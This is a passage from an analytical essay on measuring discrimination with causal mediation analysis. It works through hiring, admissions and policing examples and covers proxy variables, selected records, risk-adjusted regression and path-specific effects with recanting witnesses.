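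Studies of pay have the same difficulty with job grades and performance ratings. If a firm puts women in lower grades than equally able men but pays everyone in a grade the same, an analysis that holds grade fixed will find no direct effect of sex on pay. Lawyers and expert witnesses in American pay cases call such variables "tainted".

A reasonable rule is to use only mediators whose values were set before the firm had any contact with the applicant. This rule excludes an interview score but usually allows a degree. Some variables are harder to classify, such as the choice of department in the Berkeley data. Applicants seem to have made that choice before the university was involved, unless some departments discouraged women from applying. In that case, the university helped to produce the mediator, and the direct effect within departments leaves out that part of its conduct.

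The rule also depends on whose conduct is in question. If teachers marked girls unfairly, exam results are tainted as evidence about the schools. But an employer who relies on those results did not produce them, so a court judging only whether the employer discriminated directly could treat them as a mediator.

### Algorithms that never receive the trait

Many firms remove sex and race from the data they give to a hiring or lending program, so the program calculates its decision from the remaining inputs alone. If we treat all of these inputs as mediators, then changing an applicant's sex or race while holding the inputs fixed cannot change the decision, and the natural direct effect is zero for every applicant. We can conclude this from the list of inputs, without any data on the program's decisions.

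Plečko and Bareinboim warn that the remaining inputs may act as proxies for the trait. Suppose a firm trains a program to imitate the employer in the running example, who penalised women at both levels of qualification. The program receives each applicant's qualifications and school, but not their sex. If all the men went to boys' schools and all the women to girls' schools, the program can reproduce the employer's hiring rates exactly by giving applicants from girls' schools a lower chance of being hired.

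With both inputs treated as mediators, the program's natural direct effect is zero and its natural indirect effect is −0.24. With only qualifications treated as a mediator, its natural direct effect is −0.16, the same as the employer's. Removing sex from the inputs moved the penalty from the direct to the indirect effect without reducing it.

Few real inputs reveal sex as clearly as a girls' school, but weak clues can be combined. Suppose a file contains 11 unrelated details, each of which applies to 70% of women and 30% of men. A program that guesses "woman" whenever at least six of them apply will be correct for about 92% of applicants. If past employers penalised women, a program that imitates their decisions may use these details without explicitly guessing anyone's sex, by giving each one a small negative weight.

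Outside auditors rarely have all of a program's inputs, so they may find a direct effect even when the program never received the trait. An audit of résumé-screening models, for example, found direct effects although the résumés did not state the trait. Such an effect may be due to chance, confounding, or a poor statistical model, such as a straight line fitted to a program that uses a sharp cut-off. If the auditor can rule these out, the estimate measures the trait's influence through inputs the auditor did not record.

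The unrecorded inputs might be legitimate, like experience, or they might reveal the trait, like the name of a girls' school. An auditor can't tell which from the size of the estimated direct effect. With access to the program, the auditor can investigate by changing one input at a time and rerunning it, which is much harder to do with a human employer.

### Records that begin after a biased step

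Sometimes the records contain only one value of a mediator. A firm's promotion records cover only people it hired, and police stop records cover only people officers stopped. If the earlier decision was biased, the groups in the records may differ in ways the records do not show.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, analysed this problem for police use of force. Their unit of analysis is the encounter, which is any occasion when an officer sees a civilian. Race can affect the use of force directly or through the officer's decision to stop the civilian. The records omit every encounter that did not lead to a stop.

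Suppose officers encounter 1,000 minority civilians and 1,000 white civilians in the same circumstances. In each group, 100 people are committing an assault and 300 are jaywalking. Officers stop everyone committing an assault, but they stop only the jaywalkers who belong to a minority.

| | Minority civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for assault | 100 | 100 |
| Uses of force in these stops | 50 | 40 |
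| Stops for jaywalking | 300 | 0 |
| Uses of force in these stops | 30 | 0 |
| Force as a share of stops | 20% | 40% |
| Force as a share of encounters | 8% | 4% |

Minority civilians face twice the risk of force that white civilians do, but an analyst who had records of the stops and not of the offences would conclude that officers treat white civilians more harshly. With white civilians as the reference group, the total effect of race is four percentage points. The natural direct effect is one point, and it comes entirely from the assaults. Jaywalkers add nothing to it because officers would not have stopped them if they had been white. The remaining three points are the effect of race through the stop.

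Recording the offence would solve the problem in this example. Knox and colleagues argue that real records cannot include everything that affects both the stop and the use of force, such as an officer's suspicion or sense of threat.

They propose a correction that estimates the total effect of race on the minority civilians whom officers stopped:

effect = difference in force rates among the stopped + ρ × force rate among stopped white civilians.

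Here ρ is the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. Those stops should be compared with no force, rather than with the force that officers use on stopped white civilians. In the example, ρ is 0.75, and the formula gives −20 + 0.75 × 40 = +10 points. This is correct, because 40 of the 400 stopped minority civilians, or 10%, experienced force that they would have escaped had they been white.

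ρ cannot be calculated from the records of stops, so Knox and colleagues took it from earlier research on New York. One study compared stops with previous arrests in each racial group, and its results imply that ρ was about 0.32 for Black civilians. Another found evidence of the suspected crime in 3.8% of stops of white civilians and 2.5% of comparable stops of Black civilians, which implies that ρ was at least 1 − 2.5/3.8 = 0.34.

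Knox and colleagues then reanalysed about five million stops in New York from 2003 to 2013. The usual comparison implied that 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians were due to race, and the corrected figure was 39%. For handcuffing, the correction raised the estimated number of cases due to race from about 10,000 to 56,000. In a later *Corrigendum* (2026), they reported that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in some estimates for Black civilians, and that fixing it changed the results only slightly.

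These corrected figures are total effects, because they include force that followed from a biased stop. They also depend on the strong assumptions that officers never stop a white civilian in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass, and that white and minority encounters are alike apart from race once the analyst has adjusted for the recorded variables.

In *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) write the natural direct effect for this model as the probability that officers would stop a white civilian multiplied by the effect of race on force after a stop, assuming nothing unrecorded affects both stops and force. If officers would stop 1% of white civilians but use force 20 percentage points more often on minority civilians after a stop, the natural direct effect is 0.2 percentage points. A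 large bias after the stop can therefore look negligible when averaged over all encounters.

They also show that the natural direct and indirect effects can both be positive while the average effect among the people in the records is negative. This requires officers to sometimes stop white civilians whom they would have ignored if those civilians had belonged to a minority. If most recorded stops are of white civilians, such cases can make the average negative.

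Zhao and colleagues use a ratio of risks so that they don't have to estimate how often officers make stops. They multiply the ratio of force rates among the stopped by a correction factor, which is the odds that a stopped person is Black divided by the odds that a person in any encounter is Black. In the invented example, with minority civilians in place of Black ones, the ratio among the stopped is 20/40 = 0.5 and the correction factor is 4, which gives the true ratio of 2.

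In the New York data, the uncorrected ratio was 1.29, meaning that Black people had a 29% higher risk of force than white people. The corrected ratio was between 13.6 and 32.3, depending on which survey was used to estimate the racial mix of encounters. Residents or survey respondents may be a poor substitute for the people whom officers see. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, Black people will make up a larger share of encounters than of residents, and the corrected ratio will be too high. Knox and colleagues are also sceptical of population figures, because police often stop people who live elsewhere.

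### The dispute over selected records

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, argue that selected records can still be enough to measure discrimination at a later step. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads the police file on an arrested person and decides whether to bring charges. They ask what the decision would be if the prosecutor had perceived the person's race differently after the arrest. Any difference in the decision is a direct effect of race on charging, among arrested people only. The arrest and the police report come before the prosecutor learns the person's race, so they cannot be effects of the prosecutor's perception, even if the police were biased.

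Gaebler and colleagues' key assumption, "subset ignorability", is that among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, the race the prosecutor perceives is unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide if the person were Black, or if the person were white. An analyst who has all the information the prosecutor used can satisfy this assumption. Gaebler and colleagues simulated a county where police discriminate both when they make arrests and when they write reports. Adjusting for the police report and the person's criminal record gave the right estimate, however biased the arrests were. Leaving out the report made discrimination by prosecutors look smaller than it was.

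They then analysed 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of Black and 50% of white arrestees. After adjustment, Black arrestees were 0.8 percentage points less likely than white arrestees to face charges (95% confidence interval from 1.8 points less likely to 0.2 points more likely). A similar analysis found that men were 2.5 points more likely to face charges than comparable women. The data lacked some of what prosecutors saw, such as forensic evidence. An unrecorded factor as influential as the alleged offence could reverse the sign of the estimate for race.

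An early draft said that the formal results were the same whether one person or two made the decisions, which would extend them to an officer who both stops people and uses force. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo replied in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020) that the assumption would then almost never be true. Suppose officers stop minority civilians for jaywalking or assault but white civilians only for assault. The assumption then requires officers to be as ready to use force against a mix of jaywalkers and people committing assault as against people committing assault alone. If race is also confounded, the assumption can hold only if the bias from confounding happens to cancel exactly the bias from this difference in stops.

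The objection is convincing for police use of force. In the later version of their paper, Gaebler and colleagues accept that discrimination is difficult to measure when the same officer decides whether to stop a civilian and whether to use force, because it is hard to imagine changing the civilian's race between the two decisions. The objection is much weaker for the prosecutor example, because an analyst can be given the prosecutor's file, whereas no file contains everything an officer noticed before a stop.

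The direction of the bias is also less certain than the title of Knox and colleagues' original article suggests. Suppose two officers each encounter 100 white and 100 minority civilians. A calm officer stops 40 from each group and uses force in 10% of stops. A violent officer stops ten white and 40 minority civilians and uses force in 50% of stops. The records show force in 18% of stops of white civilians and 30% of stops of minority civilians, a gap of 12 points, although neither officer considers race after making a stop. The comparison overstates the direct effect, which is zero. It still understates the total effect on the stopped minority civilians, which is about 19 points if the violent officer would also have stopped the ten white civilians had they belonged to a minority.

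Knox and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that officers are at least as likely to use force in stops they would make regardless of the civilian's race as in stops they would make only if the civilian were a minority. This assumption is plausible when the stops differ mainly in the seriousness of the offence, but not when the most violent officers are also the most selective about whom they stop.

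Knox and colleagues suggest using highway cameras to record every passing car and matching the footage to police records of stops. Analysts could then estimate the total effect of race on the use of force against drivers. But they still could not isolate the direct effect of race after a stop, because the cameras would not record an officer's mood or suspicion.

Even a reliable estimate for one step provides little information about earlier steps. In the county that Gaebler and colleagues studied, prosecutors charged Black and white people at nearly the same rate in 1,637 cases of alleged drug possession. Yet 62% of the 748 cases they charged involved a Black person, far more than the Black share of the county's population.

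## Why the indirect effect mixes justified and unjustified influence

Suppose an auditor has complete records and a sensible list of mediators, and finds that an employer's natural direct effect is zero and its natural indirect effect is −0.10. The employer treats men and women with the same mediators alike, but women still do worse by ten percentage points. Whether the women have grounds for complaint depends on whether the mediator is more like a job requirement, such as surgical training at a hospital, or an irrelevant trait, such as height at an accounting firm. The problem with the natural indirect effect, according to Makhlouf and colleagues, is that it does not distinguish fair, explainable effects from indirect discrimination.

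The formula for the indirect effect is the same whether or not the employer has a good reason to use the mediator, so information about that reason has to come from elsewhere.

### Explaining variables and proxy variables

In Makhlouf and colleagues' hiring diagram, sex affects both an applicant's education and whether the applicant has a mechanical hobby, and the employer considers both. They class education as an explaining variable, a mediator that the employer can legitimately use in the decision. The hobby is a proxy variable, because it has no bearing on the job and mainly indicates the applicant's sex. Binkyte and colleagues draw the same distinction in their example about political belief, where an applicant's record of community service is an explaining variable and the home address is a proxy.

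*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) turned these labels into formal criteria. It calls an explaining variable "resolving" and defines it as one that the protected attribute influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". A decision exhibits unresolved discrimination if at least one path from the attribute to the decision passes through no resolving variable, and potential proxy discrimination if at least one path passes through a proxy.

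A NeurIPS reviewer asked Kilbertus and colleagues how a proxy differs from a variable that is merely not resolving. In practice, the difference matters for mediators that nobody has labelled as proxies or resolving variables. Suppose an employer also considers typing speed, and the analyst has no opinion about it. From what they call the skeptic viewpoint, every path is suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it, so typing speed counts against the employer. From the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, so typing speed does not.

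A causal diagram does not show whether a variable's influence is justified. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a proxy as an effect of the protected attribute that we choose to label as a proxy. Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), describes the labelling as a series of "deliberate judgment calls". The right label can depend on the job. For a bookkeeping job, a mechanical hobby indicates little except the applicant's likely sex, but for a job in a bicycle repair shop it is evidence of skill. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, make a similar comparison between two educational requirements that exclude more Black than white applicants. A computer science degree teaches skills that a software engineer needs, whereas the high-school diploma that Duke Power Company once required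 for certain promotions did not indicate better performance.

Researchers who audit AI systems also have to make these judgements. *PopResume* (2026), a study of AI résumé screeners, sorts résumé contents into job-relevant qualifications and demographic proxies, and cautions that how to judge each pathway depends on the legal and social context.

Paths with several mediators are harder to label. Binkyte and colleagues suggest that one explaining variable is enough to make the whole path acceptable, which seems too generous. Suppose race affects who gets a degree, graduates earn more and live in expensive districts, and an employer hires people from those districts. The path from race to the decision includes a degree, which may well be relevant to the job, but the employer never looked at anyone's degree. By the definitions of Kilbertus and colleagues, this path has no unresolved discrimination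 but shows potential proxy discrimination. It would be better to ask whether the employer has a good reason to use the last mediator on the path, since the employer acts on that one.

Even with agreement about the labels, records alone would not be enough to judge a decision rule. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this by constructing two models that generate identical data. In the first, sex affects a resolving variable, and the program's score depends only on that variable. In the second, the program adds sex to a different feature to get its score, and the sum happens to equal the resolving variable for every applicant. Only the second program uses sex directly, but an auditor with the data and no causal diagram could not tell which program produced the data.

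### Three firms that ignore sex

Comparing three invented firms shows how much the natural indirect effect leaves out. None of them considers an applicant's sex. In all three jobs, a degree is useful and a mechanical hobby is not. Sex affects both, there is no confounding, and degrees and hobbies are unrelated within each sex. At each firm, 60% of the male applicants have degrees, and 70% of the male applicants and 20% of the female applicants have the hobby.

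| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a job | 0.2, plus 0.5 with a degree | 0.2, plus 0.2 with the hobby | 0.2, plus 0.5 with a degree, plus 0.2 with the hobby |
| Women with degrees | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Men hired | 50% | 34% | 64% |
| Women hired | 40% | 24% | 64% |
| Effect through degrees | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Effect through the hobby | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Natural direct effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
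| Natural indirect effect | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

Firms A and B have the same natural effects. Firm A's indirect effect is 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.10, and firm B's is 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.7) = −0.10. But firm A selects for something the job requires, while firm B selects for something that mostly distinguishes men from women. An auditor who published only the two natural effects would report the same results for both firms.

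Firm C would appear perfectly fair, with no direct effect, no indirect effect and no gap in hiring. Its female applicants are better educated than its male applicants, which should give them a ten-point lead in hiring, but the effect of the hobby cancels that lead. Among graduates, the firm hires 84% of the men and 74% of the women. The women who lose jobs because of the hobby are not helped by other women's degrees.

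An auditor who had never recorded the hobby would have noticed something wrong at firm C. With degrees as the only mediator, the hobby's influence counts as direct, so the natural direct effect is −0.10 and the natural indirect effect is +0.10. If the auditor also records the hobby as a mediator, the natural indirect effect combines the influence of the proxy (the hobby) with that of the explaining variable (degrees). Separating the two requires an effect for each path.

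### Mixing inside a single path

Sorting the mediators would clear firm A, since its only criterion is a legitimate one. But a firm can give a legitimate criterion too much weight. Suppose the advantage graduates have in doing the job justifies adding 0.3 to their chance of being hired, and firm A adds 0.5. The indirect effect then has two parts:

- justified: 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.06
- unjustified: 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.04

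The justified and unjustified parts of the indirect effect run along the same path, from sex to degrees to hiring, so classifying mediators or paths cannot separate them. To separate them, we need to know how much a degree is worth in the job.

Giving a qualification too little weight can also put women at a disadvantage. Suppose 70% of women and 50% of men speak a second language, and the job justifies raising those applicants' chances of being hired by 20 percentage points. If the firm ignores languages, no path from gender to hiring runs through them, so they contribute nothing to the indirect effect. Yet women would gain four percentage points relative to men if the firm gave languages their proper weight.

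A mediator can also mix justified and unjustified influence before the employer uses it. Suppose applicants take an aptitude test, and those with a mechanical hobby score ten points higher only because the questions are about engines. A program that receives the test score rewards the hobby even if the firm withholds the hobby from it. Kilbertus and colleagues show that, in linear models, a program can remove such an influence if it receives the proxy, which here is the hobby, because it can then subtract the ten points.

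The figure of 0.3 depends on how the employer uses an applicant's chance of doing the job well. Suppose 70% of graduates and 40% of other applicants would do the job well. If an employer gave each applicant a chance of being hired equal to their chance of doing well, a degree would raise the chance of being hired by exactly 0.3. Few employers hire at random in this way. An employer who accepted everybody with a better than even chance of doing well would hire all the graduates and nobody else. The natural indirect effect would then be −0.20, although the share of women who would do the job well is only six percentage points lower than the share of men.

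*Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes "weak" from "strong" business necessity to deal with this kind of amplification. Under weak necessity, decisions may pass on a difference that already exists in the outcome the employer cares about, here the six points, but may not enlarge it. Strong necessity allows them to enlarge it. Performance data alone cannot settle which standard should apply. The employer could argue that it should not have to turn away a more promising applicant for a less promising one, and rejected women could answer that a moderate difference in promise has become an absolute bar.

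### Controlling for too much

Statisticians who study disparate impact call the same difficulty included-variable bias. It arises when an analyst looking for unjustified disparities adjusts for a variable that the decision-maker had no good reason to use. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate it in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions* with a model of the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* In the model, the company promotes only employees with a high-school diploma, and among them it favours those with more experience.

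Suppose 70% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have the diploma, and experience is the same in both groups. The company promotes half of the employees with a diploma and none of those without one, so it promotes 35% of white employees and 15% of Black employees. Race makes no difference among employees with the same experience and diploma status, but the full gap of 20 points appears when we hold only experience fixed. Because the Court held that the diploma requirement was unjustified, the relevant comparison is the one that holds only experience fixed.

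The first comparison correctly finds no direct discrimination but, like any like-for-like comparison, it cannot detect the indirect kind.

Leaving out the diploma works here because it is assumed to have no value in the model. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nearly every variable is at least slightly informative about qualifications, and that even the diploma probably predicted performance to some extent. An analyst can excuse all of such a variable's influence by adjusting for it, or none by leaving it out. As a middle course, the legal scholar Ian Ayres proposed keeping the variable but capping its weight at the level the business can justify.

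Some of the same researchers developed another solution in *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018). Their method, risk-adjusted regression, first uses all available information to predict the outcome the decision-maker is supposed to care about. It then compares decisions about people from different groups who have the same predicted outcome. A characteristic can therefore justify a disparity only to the extent that it helps predict that outcome.

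They applied it to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk a person they have stopped if they believe that the person has a weapon, so the relevant outcome is whether a frisk would find one. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The results depended heavily on the adjustment:

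| Comparison | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic people, relative to white people |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | about 1.7 |
| Adjusting for everything on record before the frisk | about 1.2 |
| Adjusting only for the predicted chance of a weapon | about 2 |

The second row is so low because it adjusts for reasons such as "furtive movements". Officers recorded these reasons more often for some groups than others, but they were poor predictors of a weapon. The third row is higher than the first because the white people whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed. The model's estimated chance of a weapon was 2.7% for them, 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people. The disparity persisted when the researchers allowed for a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

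In a simulation based on the same records, the decision to frisk did not depend on race, given everything else on record. Adjusting for all the recorded variables correctly showed almost no effect of race. But among people equally likely to have a weapon, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times higher for Black people and 1.7 times higher for Hispanic people than for white people. All of this disparity came from officers' reliance on characteristics that were more common among minorities and did not indicate a weapon.

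The method can be adapted to hiring. Suppose a degree and experience predict performance equally well, but a firm starts each applicant at a 0.2 chance of being hired, then adds 0.5 for a degree and only 0.1 for experience. As at firm A, 60% of men and 40% of women have degrees. Half of each sex has experience, independently of their education. Applicants with exactly one of the two qualifications are equally promising, but the qualification is a degree for 60% of these men and 40% of these women. The firm therefore hires 54% of these men and 46% of these women, a gap of eight percentage points.

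However, risk-adjusted regression would detect no problem at firm A. Only a degree predicts performance there, so any two applicants with the same predicted performance have the same educational status, and the firm treats them alike. The method tests whether a firm treats equally promising people equally, so it misses the firm's exaggeration of the difference between more and less promising people, which produced the unjustified four points.

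The prediction can also be biased. Whether a frisk finds a weapon is fairly objective, but an employer's measure of performance may be a tainted variable, such as ratings from supervisors who underrate women. A model trained on these ratings will make an unjustified gap look justified. And a decision-maker may have more than one legitimate aim. When the New York study also adjusted for location, in case different areas needed different policing, the odds ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic people but stayed at about 2 for Black people.

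### Which mediators excuse a gap

These methods assume that someone has already decided what counts as a good reason. That decision can even determine which statistical definition of fairness is appropriate. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) compare statistical parity, which requires equal decision rates for both groups, with predictive parity, which requires that the same score imply the same chance of the outcome in both. The two usually conflict. They argue that the definitions are ends of a spectrum, and that one's position on it depends on which influences one accepts as business necessity, from none (statistical parity) to all (predictive parity).

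People commonly excuse a gap either because the applicants chose the characteristic that caused it or because the job requires that characteristic. These two reasons can point in opposite directions:

| Cause of the gap | Did the applicants choose it? | Does the job require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical training, where women were free to train but fewer wanted to | yes | yes |
| Mechanical hobby, for a bookkeeping job | yes | no |
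| Surgical training, where schools kept girls out of science | no | yes |
| Height, at an accounting firm | no | no |

The hobby example suggests that choice alone is a weak excuse. Even if women chose their pastimes freely, they had no say in a bookkeeping firm's decision to reward other ones.

The third row is harder because the gap results from an earlier injustice. The hospital can argue that it did not cause the injustice, cannot undo it when hiring, and needs trained surgeons for its patients. But if every employer can give this answer, nobody is responsible for the gap, and the women's lost income may limit their daughters' education. Both arguments can be right if we separate the decision from the situation. The hospital may be justified in rejecting an untrained applicant, while the gap remains an injustice that someone, perhaps including the hospital, ought to correct by paying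 for training.

The Berkeley admissions records are a test of these ideas, because women's choice of department accounts for their lower overall admission rate. Kilbertus and colleagues use department choice as their example of a resolving variable. The best argument for treating it as one is that each committee could choose only among its department's applicants. With the same applications and places, the university could have equalised the overall rates only by favouring women over men within departments, which would be direct discrimination. It is also arguably condescending to treat women's academic interests as a mistake for the university to correct.

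The usual reply is that the choices were not entirely free. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell, who published the original analysis in 1975, thought the committees had been fair on the whole, but that upbringing and education had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Some departments may also have had a reputation for treating women badly. The admission figures would be the same whether women preferred the subjects they applied for or were avoiding the others.

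A stronger reply holds whatever women's reasons for choosing their departments. An indirect effect needs two links, and the applicants' choices explain only the link from sex to department. The link from department to admission exists because the university had far more places per applicant in some departments than in others. If it had distributed the same total number of places in proportion to applications, every department would have admitted about 39% of its applicants, and women's choices would not have lowered their admission rate.

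The university could answer that a department's size properly depends on its teachers, laboratories and funding, and on the demand for its graduates. This may be true, but it is a claim about need rather than women's choices, and the university would have to support it with evidence about its budget. The committees have a good defence if they had no say in the number of places. Whoever set those numbers would have to justify them, in addition to showing that women chose their departments.

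## Splitting the indirect effect path by path

Firm C in the previous section rewarded both degrees and a mechanical hobby. Its natural indirect effect was zero because women gained ten percentage points through degrees and lost ten through the hobby. To calculate each figure, we have to change an applicant's sex along one path and leave it unchanged along the other. Pearl described how to do this in the 2001 paper that defined the natural effects. The result is a path-specific effect, the effect carried by a chosen set of causal paths from the trait to the decision.

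The method is the one that switched off the direct path, applied to more arrows. With D for the degree and H for the hobby, the structural model of the firm is

D = f_D(X, U_D)

H = f_H(X, U_H)

Y = f_Y(X, D, H, U_Y)

X appears three times, once for each arrow that leaves it. To isolate the path through the hobby, we put x1 into the second equation and x0 into the other two:

E[Y(x0, D(x0), H(x1))] − E[Y(x0)].

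At firm C, 60% of applicants would then have degrees, the rate for men, and 20% would have the hobby, the rate for women. The firm would hire 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 54% instead of 64%, so the effect through the hobby is −0.10. If we put x1 into the first equation only, the firm would hire 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 74%, so the effect through degrees is +0.10. Putting x1 into the third equation only gives the natural direct effect, which is zero here.

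For longer paths, Pearl's rule alters the model one equation at a time. An input that reaches the equation by an arrow on a chosen path takes its new value, and every other input takes the value it would have had under x0. The path-specific effect is the total effect of X in this altered model. An auditor who reported one effect per path could distinguish firm A, which selected for degrees, from firm B, which selected for the hobby, but could not detect that firm A gave degrees too much weight.

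### A variable that needs two values

At the three firms, degrees and hobbies were unrelated within each sex. Suppose instead that universities have workshops, so people who study are more likely to take up the mechanical hobby. To keep the diagram to four variables, let sex affect the hobby only in this way:

sex (X) → degree (D) → hobby (H) → hiring (Y)

degree (D) → hiring (Y)

An auditor who accepts degrees as a criterion but not the hobby will want the effect of the upper path. This means that the hobby must respond as if the applicant had the education of a woman, while the employer sees the education of a man:

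E[Y(D(x0), H(D(x1)))] − E[Y(x0)].

D must now take two values at once, D(x1) in the equation for the hobby and D(x0) in the equation for hiring. Choosing a value of X for each arrow can no longer give D both values, because the two paths begin with the same arrow, from sex to degree.

Suppose that 60% of men and 40% of women have degrees, that 75% of graduates and 25% of other people have the hobby, and that the firm hires everyone who has both and nobody else. It hires 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% of men and 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% of women. To find the counterfactual rate, we need to know how many applicants would have a degree as either sex and how many would have one only as a man. In the first group 75% would have the hobby, and in the second, who would not have studied as women, only 25% would. Here are three possibilities:

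| Degree as either sex | Degree only as a man | Degree only as a woman | Counterfactual hiring rate | Effect of the upper path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| 24% | 36% | 16% | 0.27 | −0.18 |
| 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.15 | −0.30 |

All three rows fit the same records, and none involves hidden confounding, since the U terms for degrees, hobbies and hiring are independent in each. Pearl's models do not determine the answer, even though they imply cross-world independence, because D(x0) and D(x1) depend on the same U_D and the models do not specify how the two are related. Assigning sex, degrees and hobbies at random would not determine it either, since nobody grows up as both a man and a woman.

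Pearl gave a diagram of this kind in 2001 and left readers to work out which path-specific effects can be calculated from data. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl published the answer in 2005. As *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains, they proved that when a diagram has no hidden variables, the data determine a path-specific effect if and only if there is no "recanting witness". This is a variable on a chosen path that also leads to the decision by a second path outside the chosen set. The degree is a recanting witness here, because it has to take one value in the hobby equation and a different one in the hiring equation. Career breaks caused the same problem in an earlier section, where the natural indirect effect through qualifications required two values of the break.

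*Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) objects that, under the criterion, an effect we could calculate in a small model may become impossible to calculate once we record one more variable, whereas more information ought to help. The objection seems to me mistaken about the small model. A recanting witness that affects both a mediator and the decision is a common cause of the two, so leaving it out of the records makes it a hidden confounder. We can calculate the effect in the small model only by assuming that no such confounder exists.

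### What we can still calculate

Often the auditor can instead ask about the combined effect of paths that the data cannot separate. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a diagram with four paths. In hiring, these would be the direct path, one through degrees alone, one through the hobby alone, and one through degrees and then the hobby. The data determine the effects along the first and third paths, but only the combined effect along the second and fourth. So the auditor can find out how much sex affects hiring through degrees, but not how much of that effect then passes through the hobby.

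An auditor can know in advance that a set of permitted paths will cause no problems if it meets a condition called backward closure, which comes from a theorem by Plečko and Bareinboim. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) applies the condition to a list of explaining variables chosen by the analyst. A path is permitted if it contains at least one variable on the list. The list is backward closed if, for every variable on it, it also includes all of that variable's direct causes that are affected by the trait.

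This works because, on any permitted path, the variable just before an explaining variable is both a cause of that variable and an effect of the trait, so it must also be on the list. The same is true of the variable before that, all the way back to the first one after the trait. A path is therefore permitted exactly when its first mediator is on the list. Each arrow leaving the trait then belongs only to permitted paths or only to forbidden ones, so it never has to carry two values.

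In the hiring example, a list containing only the degree is backward closed, but a list containing only the hobby is not, because the degree affects the hobby. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can be inconvenient. If a mechanical hobby instead made teenagers more likely to study engineering, an auditor who wanted to excuse the degree would also have to excuse the hobby.

Backward closure also relies on the rule that one explaining variable makes a whole path nondiscriminatory, which is too generous for the reason given in the previous section. Here, the employer's reward for the hobby would count as nondiscriminatory whenever a degree led to the hobby. I think the opposite rule, that one proxy makes a whole path discriminatory, gives the better answer, but it makes the degree a recanting witness, so the effect is impossible to calculate. An analyst who chooses the first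 rule because the software can handle it is settling a moral question on mathematical grounds.

An analyst who keeps the harder question can either calculate a range or add an assumption. Zhang, Wu and Wu calculate a range for indirect discrimination in *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*. In the example, the range runs from −0.10 in the first row of the table to −0.30 in the last. Okanović and colleagues instead assume that people keep their rank, so that someone among the best-educated 40% of women would also have been among the best-educated 40% of men. Everyone who would have a degree as a woman would then have one as a man, so the first row applies and the effect is −0.10. This assumption is plausible for many people, but no records could confirm it.

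A third group of researchers changes the definition of the effect. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) proposes path-specific effects that data can determine even when there is a recanting witness, and that are zero when the path affects no one. However, the effects of the separate paths no longer add up exactly to the total effect.

### Early methods for removing forbidden effects

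Computer scientists took up path-specific effects in the late 2010s, mostly to train prediction programs on biased records. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, defined direct discrimination as the effect of the arrow from trait to decision, and indirect discrimination as the effect of all paths that pass through at least one proxy. They counted an effect as discrimination only if it exceeded five percentage points in either direction, a threshold they attribute to Britain's 1975 legislation on sex discrimination.

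They tried the test on two datasets, with a computer program drawing the causal diagrams from associations in the data and marital status as the proxy:

| | Adult dataset (65,123 records) | Dutch census of 2001 (60,421 records) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | income | occupation |
| Direct effect of being a man | 2.5 points | 22.0 points |
| Effect through marital status | 17.5 points | 0.1 points |
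| Direct effect after removal | 1.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Effect through marital status after removal | 4.9 points | 0.1 points |

By their criterion, the first dataset shows indirect discrimination against women and the second shows direct discrimination. Both conclusions need caution. No single employer decided everyone's occupation in the Netherlands, so the 22 points measure any influence of sex that does not pass through the recorded variables, rather than how anyone treated women. An effect of 17.5 points through marital status requires a large difference between men's and women's marriage rates in the data. Such a difference would be nearly impossible in a whole population, since men mostly marry women. It may come from how people were selected for the dataset, in which case it is not an effect of sex.

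To remove the discrimination, Zhang and colleagues altered the probability of each decision given its causes, changing the data as little as possible while bringing both effects under the threshold. Two of the figures after removal are almost exactly five points because the method removes only the excess over the threshold. When a recanting witness prevented them from calculating the indirect effect, they deleted arrows into the decision until the witness was gone, which is safe but may also discard legitimate information.

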